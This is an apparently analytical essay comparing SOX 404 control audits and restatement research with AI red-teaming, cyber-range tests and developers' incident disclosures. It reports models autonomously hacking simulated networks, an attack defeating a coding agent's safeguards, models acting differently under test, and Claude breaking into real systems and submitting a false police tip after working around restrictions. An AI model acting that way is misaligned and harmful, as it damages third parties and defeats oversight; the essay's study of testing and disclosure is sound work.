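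The PCAOB tried to prevent such failures in its first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2) of March 2004, by giving auditors detailed instructions on matters from walkthroughs to how many of a company's sites to cover. Palmrose, who was a deputy chief accountant at the SEC from 2006 to 2008, calls the standard "very prescriptive". It also restricted auditors' use of what they had learned in earlier years and of work by other people, such as a company's internal auditors.

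AS 2 also required auditors to evaluate how managers assessed their controls, and this requirement did more to encourage ritual. The SEC had given managers no guidance on how to carry out that assessment, so they turned to the auditing standard and did what they expected their auditors to look for. Managers were now assessing their controls partly for the auditor's benefit, which is very close to Power's description of organisations building records to give an inspector something to inspect. In 2006 a PCAOB staff member said the board planned to revise AS 2 "to keep it from collapsing under its own weight."

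*Lifting the Curse of the SOX* (2007), a law review article, criticized companies' "misdirected focus on the minutiae" of controls at the expense of the wider control environment, which includes the attitude of a company's leaders. The Institute of Internal Auditors, however, told the SEC that the first year of compliance had engaged boards and managers and given staff a broader understanding of controls. The institute's members and the accounting firms had much to gain from the work.

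The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), later renumbered AS 2201, replaced AS 2 for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. It no longer required auditors to evaluate management's process for assessing controls or to give a separate opinion on management's assessment. Auditors could test a control less if it had performed well in earlier years, rely more on competent and objective internal auditors, and focus on the areas of greatest risk. The standard recommended walkthroughs instead of requiring them.

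If AS 2 had demanded only useless paperwork, control quality should have stayed the same after 2007. *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control* (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016) tested this using accruals, the entries companies make for money they have earned or owe but have not yet received or paid. Accruals involve estimates, so weak controls tend to make them less reliable. The study used accruals from later, unaudited quarterly accounts so that corrections made during the annual audit would not make controls look better than they were.

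Schroeder and Shepardson found that control audits brought benefits at first, but that after the standard changed, control quality at companies with the audits deteriorated relative to companies without them. They found only limited evidence that managers' own assessments under 404(a) had any effect.

The early benefit suggests that the first audits were more than ritual, and the later decline suggests that some of the work that looked like box-ticking was useful. But the measure is indirect, and the new standard came just before the financial crisis, which could have affected large and small companies differently. The comparison group also changed, because smaller companies had to start assessing their own controls from December 2007. This change probably does not explain the result, because self-assessment seems to have had little effect. That finding may matter most for AI, where the law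 mostly relies on developers to assess themselves.

Palmrose also thinks regulators were wrong to make "audit efficiency" a goal. In 2006 the PCAOB promised to use its inspections to check whether auditors were saving money, and the SEC promised to check whether the inspections encouraged this. Such promises give auditors a reason to stop looking sooner.

### A red-team test, step by step

Now suppose the software company wants an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. It hires a red team to attack the agent before putting it into use.

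The team begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. In this example, the attacker is a fraudster who wants the agent to pay the wrong account, and who can send the company an invoice but cannot see inside the AI model. The threat model serves the same purpose as the auditor's question "what could go wrong?", and an omission is just as serious. If the threat model leaves out dishonest employees, the team will learn nothing about them from the test.

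Then the team and the company agree on access. The testers may get only what a customer would have, or a version without safeguards and a view of the model's reasoning. They also need time, but the UK government's AI Security Institute often has only a short window with a model before its release, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

Red-teaming differs most from an audit in how it makes its attempts. An auditor checks the same 25 contracts whatever the first one shows, while a red-teamer sends the agent a deceptive invoice and uses the result to change the next one. Red-teamers also have to repeat each attempt, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and an attack that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth.

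The team could score only completed thefts or also give credit for partial progress. The AI Security Institute does both in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The team must also choose between counting the challenges a model solves at least once and averaging its success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a set of longer attacks. Whether a model succeeds at least once is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying. Difficulty grades are also rough, since the same model solved 39% of one set's "hard" challenges and only 30% of its "medium" ones.

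A red team also needs a rule for when to stop. An auditor stops when there is enough evidence for an opinion, but a red team usually stops when it runs out of time or money. The institute limits the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt on The Last Ones. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the attacker could not break in within the limits set. A claim that "no attack succeeded" is close to worthless unless it comes with the number of attempts, the time allowed and the skill of the attackers.

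The last step is the report. For auditors, AS 2201 prescribes its section headings and when the opinion must be adverse. Red-teamers have no common format or grading scale. OpenAI grades its own models against thresholds it wrote. Under its definition, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. That definition is demanding and fairly clear, but another developer can choose a different one.

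### Confirming a list and searching beyond it

The auditor of the software company mostly confirms that listed controls operate. This approach has advantages because two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions, and the auditor can say which risks the work covered. The company also has to state in writing that it has told the auditor about every deficiency it found in its own assessment, so the auditor can build on those findings.

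An auditor who works from a list may never discover a failure outside it. Walkthroughs and asking what could go wrong give auditors some chance of finding unexpected failures, but the search is limited by design. AS 2201 does not require auditors to look for flaws less severe than a material weakness. It also bars them from reporting that they noted no such flaws, because readers might assume they had looked.

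Red-teaming is supposed to be an open-ended search for failures. A single successful attack proves that a system can fail, much as an auditor needs less evidence under AS 2201 to find a control ineffective than to find it effective. But a red team that finds nothing cannot know what share of the possible attacks it has tried, because nobody has a list of them.

Red teams often work from lists too. They may run a fixed set of known attacks, which is cheaper and makes models easier to compare. The developer can then prepare for those specific attacks, much as managers prepared for AS 2. Sometimes a test based on a list turns into an open search by accident. OpenAI tested its Astra model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and the model also found and used two others that were not on the list.

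In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed research and recent exercises by AI companies. They found that red-teamers disagreed about what they were testing, how to test it and what should follow from the results, and that the purpose was often vague. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

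Some of this criticism is out of date. The best tests now have a defined target, a stated number of runs and a threshold for judging the result, and some testers publish their own mistakes. But the criticism still applies to Europe's legal duty to red-team, because Article 55 leaves the number of runs and the threshold to the developer.

### A test that overturned its makers' expectations

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, is the clearest recent case of red-teaming that found something real. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself, and it imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, but it planted none in Zero Energy. The earlier ranges therefore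 measured whether a model could find a listed failure, while Zero Energy required an open search.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in mid-November, before OpenAI released it and without the safeguards that normally limit its help with hacking. The model broke in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

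The institute had expected the range to last much longer. Its surprise is good evidence against theatre, since a ritual test tends to confirm what its organisers already believe. The result also supported OpenAI's decision to rate the models "Critical", and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity requests.

The institute gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Because the institute disclosed this error, readers can tell that the test shows the models can take over a hardened network from a partial foothold, but not whether they could have gained that foothold themselves. The next version of the range will test the two abilities separately.

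The test had other limits, which bias its results in different directions. No security team was watching the network, so the models did not have to avoid detection. The range was smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The safeguards were off, so the test measured what the models can do, not how hard it would be to make the public version do it. Finally, a specialist government body ran the test. The results show how much a thorough test can find, but a developer testing to meet a legal duty need not search as hard.

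### How much a clean result rules out

A model that usually failed would be very unlikely to succeed in all twelve runs, so twelve successes are strong evidence that it doesn't usually fail. Twelve runs that find no flaw are much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Suppose the finance manager's approval fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and the auditor draws 25 entries at random. The chance that all 25 are clean is (1 − *p*)²⁵. If the control fails one time in twenty, that chance is 28%, so a clean sample would be no surprise. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

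(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.11

At that level of confidence, a clean sample of 25 therefore rules out only failure rates above about 11%, while 1,000 clean trials rule out rates above about 0.3%. For large samples, three divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of this limit.

A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. The looser bound is less of a problem in accounting than in AI, because one contract recorded in the wrong year rarely makes a large company's accounts materially wrong, and another control may catch the error. If an AI system helps one person make a weapon, that single failure may be enough to cause a disaster.

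Both bounds also assume that the trials are a random sample of the cases that matter. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so even a very large number of trials could mislead. The assumption also fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a certain odd phrasing always defeats a safeguard, but ordinary users would type it once in a billion requests. A thousand random trials will almost certainly miss it and record no failures, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing will use it in every request, and the safeguard will fail each time.

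*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar case from 2026 involving Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. A researcher then designed an attack that worked about 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. If the firm's 720 runs had been independent random trials, they would have bounded the failure rate below about 0.4%. Counting only the 72 scenarios is more reasonable, since repeating a scenario reveals little about the ones nobody wrote, and gives a bound of about 4%. The researcher's attack succeeded far more often than either bound because it did not come from the set of cases the firm had sampled.

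Fraudsters choose their inputs too. A sales director who knows that the finance manager checks only contracts above a certain size can split a large one in two. Under AS 2201, auditors should vary their tests from year to year to make them harder to predict, and should pay attention to unusual entries near the end of a period. This works fairly well against someone who has to act before the audit and guess where the auditor will look. An attacker on an AI system usually acts after the testing is over and can easily try again. If a safeguard fails 0.3% of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

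## How often existing weaknesses are reported, and what reporting costs a company

Section 404 requires companies to tell investors about weaknesses in their controls. Yet most companies whose weak controls led to errors in their accounts had told investors that the controls were effective. The minority that had warned investors were, if anything, more likely to face lawsuits and changes of management when the errors came out.

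### Working backwards from restatements

Nobody can directly count the weaknesses that companies leave out of their reports, so Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, started from restatements. They took companies whose restated errors they could trace to weak controls, then read the control reports those companies had published with the original accounts. Every company in the sample had a weakness, so any report of effective controls was wrong.

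Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported one also fell over time, which suggested to Rice and Weber that a recent drop in reported weaknesses might not reflect better controls.

Other studies have looked for warnings in different samples. *The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022) compared 53 restating companies with 53 that had clean accounts, all above the size at which 404(b) normally applies. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) examined alleged frauds identified from settled shareholder lawsuits and federal enforcement actions. In the published version of that study, auditors had reported a weakness before 36 of 127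 alleged frauds, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been* (2017). The largest sample of restating companies comes from *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015), which mainly examines the penalties that followed.

| Study | Companies or cases | What counted as a warning | Share with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Weber | Restating companies with known control weaknesses | A weakness reported while the accounts were wrong | 32.4% |
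| Rice and colleagues | 659 companies that restated between late 2004 and 2010 | A weakness reported before the restatement | 20% |
| Radu and Segalin Zanella | 53 restating companies, 2005 to 2018 | An adverse audit opinion while the accounts were wrong or in the year before | 34% |
| Donelson and colleagues | 127 frauds that came to light between 2005 and 2010 | An auditor's report of a weakness in the preceding three years | 28% |

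The 20% figure is the lowest partly because that sample includes companies that may have had adequate controls and still made a mistake. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that 314 of the 525 companies that gave no warning acknowledged a weakness when they restated. Leaving out the other 211 raises the share that gave a warning to 30%. The 34% figure rests on only 53 companies, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 47%. The first two samples probably share many companies, and most of the evidence comes from the first decade of the mandate. Still, the share is not much above a third in any of the four samples.

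More recent evidence also suggests that companies tend to report control weaknesses after a restatement rather than before it. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* covers 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022. Companies that restated were more likely than others to have control problems, but the weaknesses that managers disclosed were "not predictive of restatements". XBRL International's summary of that research, *Fewer financial restatements signal rising data quality*, explains that control reports typically identified problems only after a company had announced its restatement. GAO read 100 restatement announcements from 2022 and 2023 and found that managers cited ineffective controls in 93 of them.

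### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and that companies and auditors report weaknesses at the rate Rice and Weber found. They report 32 of the 100 and, to keep the example simple, never report a weakness that doesn't exist. The other 968 companies get clean reports, and 68 of those have a weakness:

68 ÷ 968 ≈ 7%

An investor would put the chance of a weakness at 10% before reading a company's report, and should put it at 7% after reading a clean one. The second figure would be 5.3% if companies reported half of all weaknesses, and zero only if they reported every one. A clean report is therefore weak reassurance, although its wording is equally confident whether auditors catch a third of weaknesses or nearly all of them.

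An adverse report gives investors evidence of a higher risk of fraud. Donelson and colleagues examined 14,093 annual audit opinions on controls, of which 1,488 were adverse, and matched companies with adverse opinions to similar companies with clean ones. Fraud came to light within three years at 2.49% of the companies with adverse opinions and 0.92% of the matched companies.

This result bears on the worry that control audits catch careless clerks and miss dishonest executives. More than 90% of the fraud cases named the chief executive or the chief financial officer. Donelson and colleagues found that the extra risk of fraud came entirely from companies with weaknesses in company-wide controls, such as too few competent accountants or poor supervision of subsidiaries. Fraud was no more likely at companies with a weakness only in one particular account or process. Of 27 frauds already under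 way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in an area where the auditor had found one. It seems that an accounting department too weak to challenge executives is a better sign that they are cheating than a missing receipts check, which indicates little.

Adverse opinions may be linked to fraud only because they attract lawyers and investigators, who then find frauds that would have stayed hidden at other companies. Donelson and colleagues tested this by excluding cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the disclosed weakness, and by allowing for unusually high audit fees the following year. The link remained, and they also found more signs of manipulation in the accounts of companies with adverse opinions.

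If control reports were pure ritual, they would not separate riskier companies from safer ones in this way. But no fraud came to light within three years at 97.5% of the companies with adverse opinions, so an adverse opinion alone does not make fraud likely. The finding need not conflict with the Center for Audit Quality's, because the centre studied managers' reports from a later decade and restatements of every kind, only 3% of which involved fraud.

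### Missed or hidden

Estimates drawn from restating companies are weaker because these companies are a selected group. A company that finds a weakness early can check the affected accounts and correct them before publication, so it has nothing to restate and never enters the sample. The reporting rate for all weaknesses could therefore be well above a third. If it were 60%, a clean report in the example above would lower the risk from 10% to about 4%.

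Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. This selection could also make their 32.4% reporting rate too high, because the sample omits companies that declared their controls effective and whose misstatements nobody ever discovered. Nobody knows how many such companies there are, so 32.4% is a good estimate for weaknesses that led to a restatement but a poor one for weaknesses in general.

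The second difficulty is hindsight. Donelson and colleagues note that auditors routinely amend their control reports after a restatement, so a weakness that is obvious in the amended report may have been hard to see at the time. For example, a subsidiary might value an unusual contract wrongly because its only specialist misunderstood a new rule. Once the error is public, anyone can say that the company needed a second specialist, but an auditor testing last year's approvals might have had no reason to ask whether it did.

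*Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk* (Calvin, 2017) supports this more innocent account, with results suggesting that auditors fail to discover most material weaknesses in the first year they exist. Calvin attributes the lag to limited time and staff, and to standards that leave unplanned tests to the auditor's judgement. An auditor can therefore miss a weakness while following the rules. Cunningham puts more of the blame on the controls, arguing that companies have unintentionally come to design controls that are easy to audit. Such controls could pass their tests but let errors through.

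Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness when they stood to lose more from reporting it, which suggests that bad luck and limited time don't explain every miss. Companies were less likely to report if they needed to raise money from outside, or if they paid their auditor large fees for work other than the audit. Larger companies and clients of the biggest audit firms were also less likely to report. Companies were more likely to report if their auditor had put in more effort, if they had recently changed auditor or managers, or if they were in poor financial health or had a history of control problems.

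Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. Large companies are complicated, so their weaknesses may be harder to find, and auditors who put in more effort should find more of them. Rice and Weber warn against reading much into the result on big audit firms, because auditors influence whether a company restates. The pattern for companies that need outside money is harder to explain innocently, because that need gives managers a motive to stay silent but doesn't obviously make weaknesses harder to detect.

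A different sample supports the same conclusion. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that first gave themselves clean reports for 2004 and later amended them with 344 that reported their weaknesses from the start. The companies that amended their reports were larger, more often used a Big 4 auditor, spent a larger share of their total fees on non-audit work, and had audit committees that met less often. These are correlations from one year and cannot show that anyone hid weaknesses, but if hindsight alone explained the amendments, these differences would have to be coincidences.

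An investor who relied on a clean report loses the same money whether the auditor missed the weakness or the company hid it. The difference matters to a regulator because punishment can deter companies from hiding weaknesses, but it doesn't give auditors more time to find them.

### Disclosure without a control audit

Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, studied how much the outside audit adds by comparing small companies that began reporting at different times between 2003 and 2008, some with a control audit and some with only a report by managers. The share disclosing a material weakness rose substantially when small companies had their first 404(b) audit, and by a similar amount when companies exempt from the audit published their first management reports.

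On this evidence, managers of small companies can produce about as many disclosures as a control audit would. But the exempt companies still had an ordinary audit of their accounts. If the auditor found an error, managers had to explain it, and the cause was often a weak control. Kinney and Shepardson suggest that tracing known accounting mistakes to their causes may yield many disclosures even without management reports. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for self-assessment at companies whose figures an outsider already checks than at companies without such a check.

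Even when the number of disclosures is similar, the clean reports may not be equally reliable. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that, among companies that had declared their controls effective, later restatement rates were 46% higher where only managers had made the assessment. That is a raw comparison, so the smaller size of exempt companies probably accounts for some of the gap. Disclosure numbers could be similar while restatement rates differ if managers readily report weaknesses that an error has already exposed but are worse at finding the rest. That would also explain why Schroeder and Shepardson found little sign that management assessments improved controls.

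### The price of having warned investors

A company that hides a weakness and later restates appears to have broken the rule twice, so it would be expected to fare worse than one that warned investors before restating. Rice and colleagues tested this on their 659 restating companies by comparing the 134 that had warned investors with the 525 that had not, controlling for the size and length of the misstatement and how badly the share price reacted.

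They found no evidence that silence made a penalty more likely. Most of the differences ran the other way. Compared with companies that had given no warning, those that had disclosed a weakness were:

- 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit
- 15 to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or chief financial officer within a year
- 6 to 9% more likely to change auditor
- about 6% more likely to face SEC enforcement, although the evidence for this is weaker

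The pattern held even in cases with evidence that the misstatement was deliberate, where one would most expect regulators to punish a false report on controls.

Weber attributes the result to what an accuser has to prove. Investors who sue over errors in the accounts must show intent, and the weakness that the law required the company to disclose is evidence that managers knew of the danger. The disclosure makes the SEC's task easier for the same reason, Weber told the UConn School of Business in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*. Managers who reported effective controls can say that the error surprised them.

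The sample contains only companies that restated, so the result does not show that disclosing a weakness leaves every company worse off. The figures leave out any benefit to companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and avoided a restatement. Some of the companies that warned investors before restating may have known of a problem and neglected it, and a court or board could reasonably judge them more harshly than a company that never knew. A company may also replace its finance chief as part of fixing the weakness. The evidence that companies went unpunished for failing to report weaknesses is stronger than the evidence that reporting them caused the penalties.

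A lack of penalties for failing to report weaknesses would be enough to weaken the mandate. Rice and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why most companies that restated their accounts had earlier claimed their controls were effective.

### Safe harbours and stricter enforcement

A regulator could change this incentive by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a person who meets certain conditions. Here it might prevent investors from using a company's honest report of a weakness as evidence that managers intended to mislead them. Alternatively, the regulator could penalise declaring controls effective when managers knew, or should have known, that they were not.

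A simple calculation shows how far each would have to go. Suppose managers know of a weakness and think there is a probability *r* that it will lead to a restatement. Disclosing it costs the company *c* at once, for example through dearer loans. If the company later restates, it faces penalties of *D* if it had disclosed the weakness and *S* if it had kept silent. Its expected cost is *c* + *rD* if it discloses and *rS* if it does not, so disclosure is cheaper only when:

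*S* − *D* > *c* ÷ *r*

If disclosing a weakness costs a company $1 million and the chance of a restatement is 10%, disclosure saves money on average only if the penalties after a restatement are over $10 million higher for a company that stayed silent than for one that disclosed. The rarer restatements are, the bigger that gap has to be. The findings of Rice and colleagues suggest that the gap was zero or negative.

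A safe harbour that removed only the extra penalty for having disclosed would bring the gap up to zero, but disclosing would still leave the company $10 million worse off than staying silent. To make up that $10 million by itself, the safe harbour would also have to excuse much of the liability for the misstatement, including liability to investors harmed by the wrong accounts. A company could also publish a vague list of possible weaknesses every year to claim the protection.

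But there is a good argument for giving companies some legal protection when they disclose weaknesses. If written knowledge of a flaw can be used in court, managers have a reason not to look for flaws, which defeats the purpose of the mandate. A narrow safe harbour could cover prompt and specific disclosures of a weakness while leaving companies liable for false accounts.

Rice and colleagues favour enforcement, arguing that the existing federal ban on untrue statements about material facts covers a company's certification of its controls. They concede that strict enforcement would be difficult because judging controls takes so much discretion. Matthew Ege, one of the fraud study's researchers, also told the American Accounting Association that the study's findings should encourage regulators to penalise omissions.

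If enforcement is indiscriminate, managers and auditors who fear punishment for any weakness they miss could protect themselves by reporting weaknesses everywhere. Adverse reports would then stop distinguishing risky companies from safe ones. Penalties for people who knew of a weakness and concealed it carry less of that danger, though knowing concealment is harder to prove than a missed weakness. On balance, the calculation supports these targeted penalties combined with a narrow safe harbour, because a safe harbour alone would have to be very generous to make disclosure worthwhile. The calculation leaves out managers' consciences and the chance that disclosure leads to a repair, both of which would make disclosure more attractive.

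### What AI developers have disclosed

Researchers cannot repeat Rice and Weber's study for AI because they have no list of restatements to work back from. They can look at individual disclosures instead, and the best documented in 2026 come from Anthropic.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed Claude's three break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

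Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outside check on a sample of that review would make it more convincing, since one version of Claude was judging the conduct of other versions.

The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, the kind of lag that Calvin describes in accounting. Such a delay can occur without anyone hiding anything. Preparing records for METR led Anthropic to find the incident itself. This is only one case, but it suggests that an outside review can improve a company's own search before the reviewer has read anything.

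A smaller incident drew more public anger. On 18 July Anthropic asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

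CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models, including a case in which Claude submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. It said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

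The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip unacceptable and complained that nobody had informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). Anthropic needs better monitoring if it took most of the 81 days to discover the tip, or a reporting deadline if it knew earlier and waited. The incident laws in California and New York set deadlines for reports to state offices, but they focus on much more serious events than a false tip that went to a spam folder.

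OpenAI also published six reports in September of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. People outside these companies cannot tell what share of incidents the published ones represent. A developer that publishes ten incidents may have more accidents than one that publishes none, or it may look harder and publish what it finds.

### What outside reviewers saw and could not publish

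A better test of a company's public account is to let an outsider compare it with its private one. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, including a list of ways its assessment might be wrong, and shared a fuller version with METR.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's first verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section covers the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

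The private version changed METR's view of Anthropic's model monitoring in particular. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The overall conclusion still held, just as a company's accounts can be correct even when the controls behind them are weak.

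Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR.

The wider access let METR see more, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The disagreement resembles one between an auditor and a company's managers over whether a flaw is a significant deficiency or a material weakness.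 In accounting, that classification determines whether the public hears about the flaw, whereas METR was able to publish its doubt.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR, the evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. A pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year had involved much less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

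Commercial secrecy is a fair reason for some redactions, and financial auditors do not publish their working papers either. But the PCAOB can inspect those papers, whereas readers of METR's November assessment have to trust its judgement of the missing evidence. Readers still learn more from this arrangement than from a public report by the developer alone, because they know that an outsider disagreed and roughly where.

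### Whether candour pays in AI

The clearest official consequence so far is an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which confirmed in October 2026 that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) states that the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs.

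Both companies had disclosed incidents, and the FTC may be responding to the incidents, to the disclosures or to both, so the subpoenas do not clearly show that it is punishing candour. The investigation began in the summer, so Anthropic's October report cannot have caused it. The break-ins affected real organisations, including Hugging Face, and might well have become public even if the developers had said nothing.

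To find out whether disclosing an incident hurts a developer, a researcher would need to compare companies that disclosed one with companies that hid a similar incident and were later caught. Rice and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because their sample included 525 companies that had given no warning. The public evidence on AI includes no comparable group. It also doesn't show that disclosure is rewarded, since no regulator has publicly reduced a penalty or closed an inquiry because a developer came forward.

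The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and a claim of deception is easier to support when a company's own records show that it knew its safeguards were weaker than it told customers. Developers that search thoroughly for incidents and write down what they find create more of these records than developers that look less carefully, and they can less easily say that they did not know.

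## Whether reported weaknesses are repaired

Section 404 requires companies to report material weaknesses but not to fix them. Most larger companies have still fixed theirs within about two years. Small companies exempt from the outside audit have been much slower, and at least one company reported weaknesses ten years in a row. AI developers have also fixed faults that government testers found, but no AI law sets a date for an outsider to check the repair.

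### From disclosure to a clean opinion

The software company's finance manager approved December contracts that customers had not signed. If that is a material weakness, the company must state in its annual report that its controls are ineffective and describe the problem. Companies usually publish a repair plan too, and this one might plan to hire a revenue accountant and make the order system reject any contract without a signature date.

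As the company carries out the plan, it has to disclose material changes in its controls every quarter, according to *Understanding and Remediating Material Weaknesses in Public Companies* (2025), a guide from the accounting firm Moss Adams. At the next year end, managers assess the controls again, and the auditor tests them if the company is subject to 404(b). If the new control works and there is no other material weakness, the company gets a clean opinion.

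That opinion covers only the last day of the year, so a control can be broken until autumn and still pass. A company that doesn't want to wait can hire its auditor under the PCAOB's *AS 6115* to report whether a particular weakness still exists on a date the managers choose. This check is optional and doesn't cover the company's other controls.

Moss Adams warns that broadly worded weaknesses, such as a lack of staff, are harder to repair than narrow ones that identify the failed control. Broad wording is common. In four of the five years that KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers, at least 98% of the companies reporting weaknesses cited poor documentation, policies or procedures, a description too general to give managers much idea of what to repair.

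### How many companies finish the repair

Goh (2009), in *Audit Committees, Boards of Directors and Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, followed 208 companies that were large enough to need a control audit and had disclosed a material weakness between July 2003 and December 2004. Goh counted a company as repaired only when its auditor gave a clean opinion on its controls as a whole, so partial repairs did not count. By their first Section 404 report, 76 companies (37%) had met this standard. Another 73 met it by their second report, and the other 59 (28%) received adverse opinions both times.

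These shares may overstate how many companies repaired their controls, because Goh had to leave out 104 companies that had ended their stock registration or whose annual reports were missing or late. Some had probably been bought, but others may have been in serious trouble. If none of the 104 had repaired its controls, the share repaired by the second report would fall from 72% to 48%.

Smaller companies, which had no control audit, were much less likely than larger ones to repair reported weaknesses, according to figures from Munsif and Singhvi that the SEC cited when it widened the exemption in 2020. Of 83 larger companies that reported a weakness in 2008, 64 (77%) reported none in 2009, compared with 49 of 160 smaller companies (31%). The SEC also noted that *Changes in Corporate Governance* (Johnstone, Li and Rupley, 2011) had found a repair rate for earlier years similar to that of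 the larger companies.

The gap does not prove that auditors cause repairs. A company with three people in its accounts office may be unable to afford a fourth to separate their duties, and extra money was hard to get in 2009. But the figure for small companies also relies on managers' own reports, and an auditor might have rejected some of those 49 repairs.

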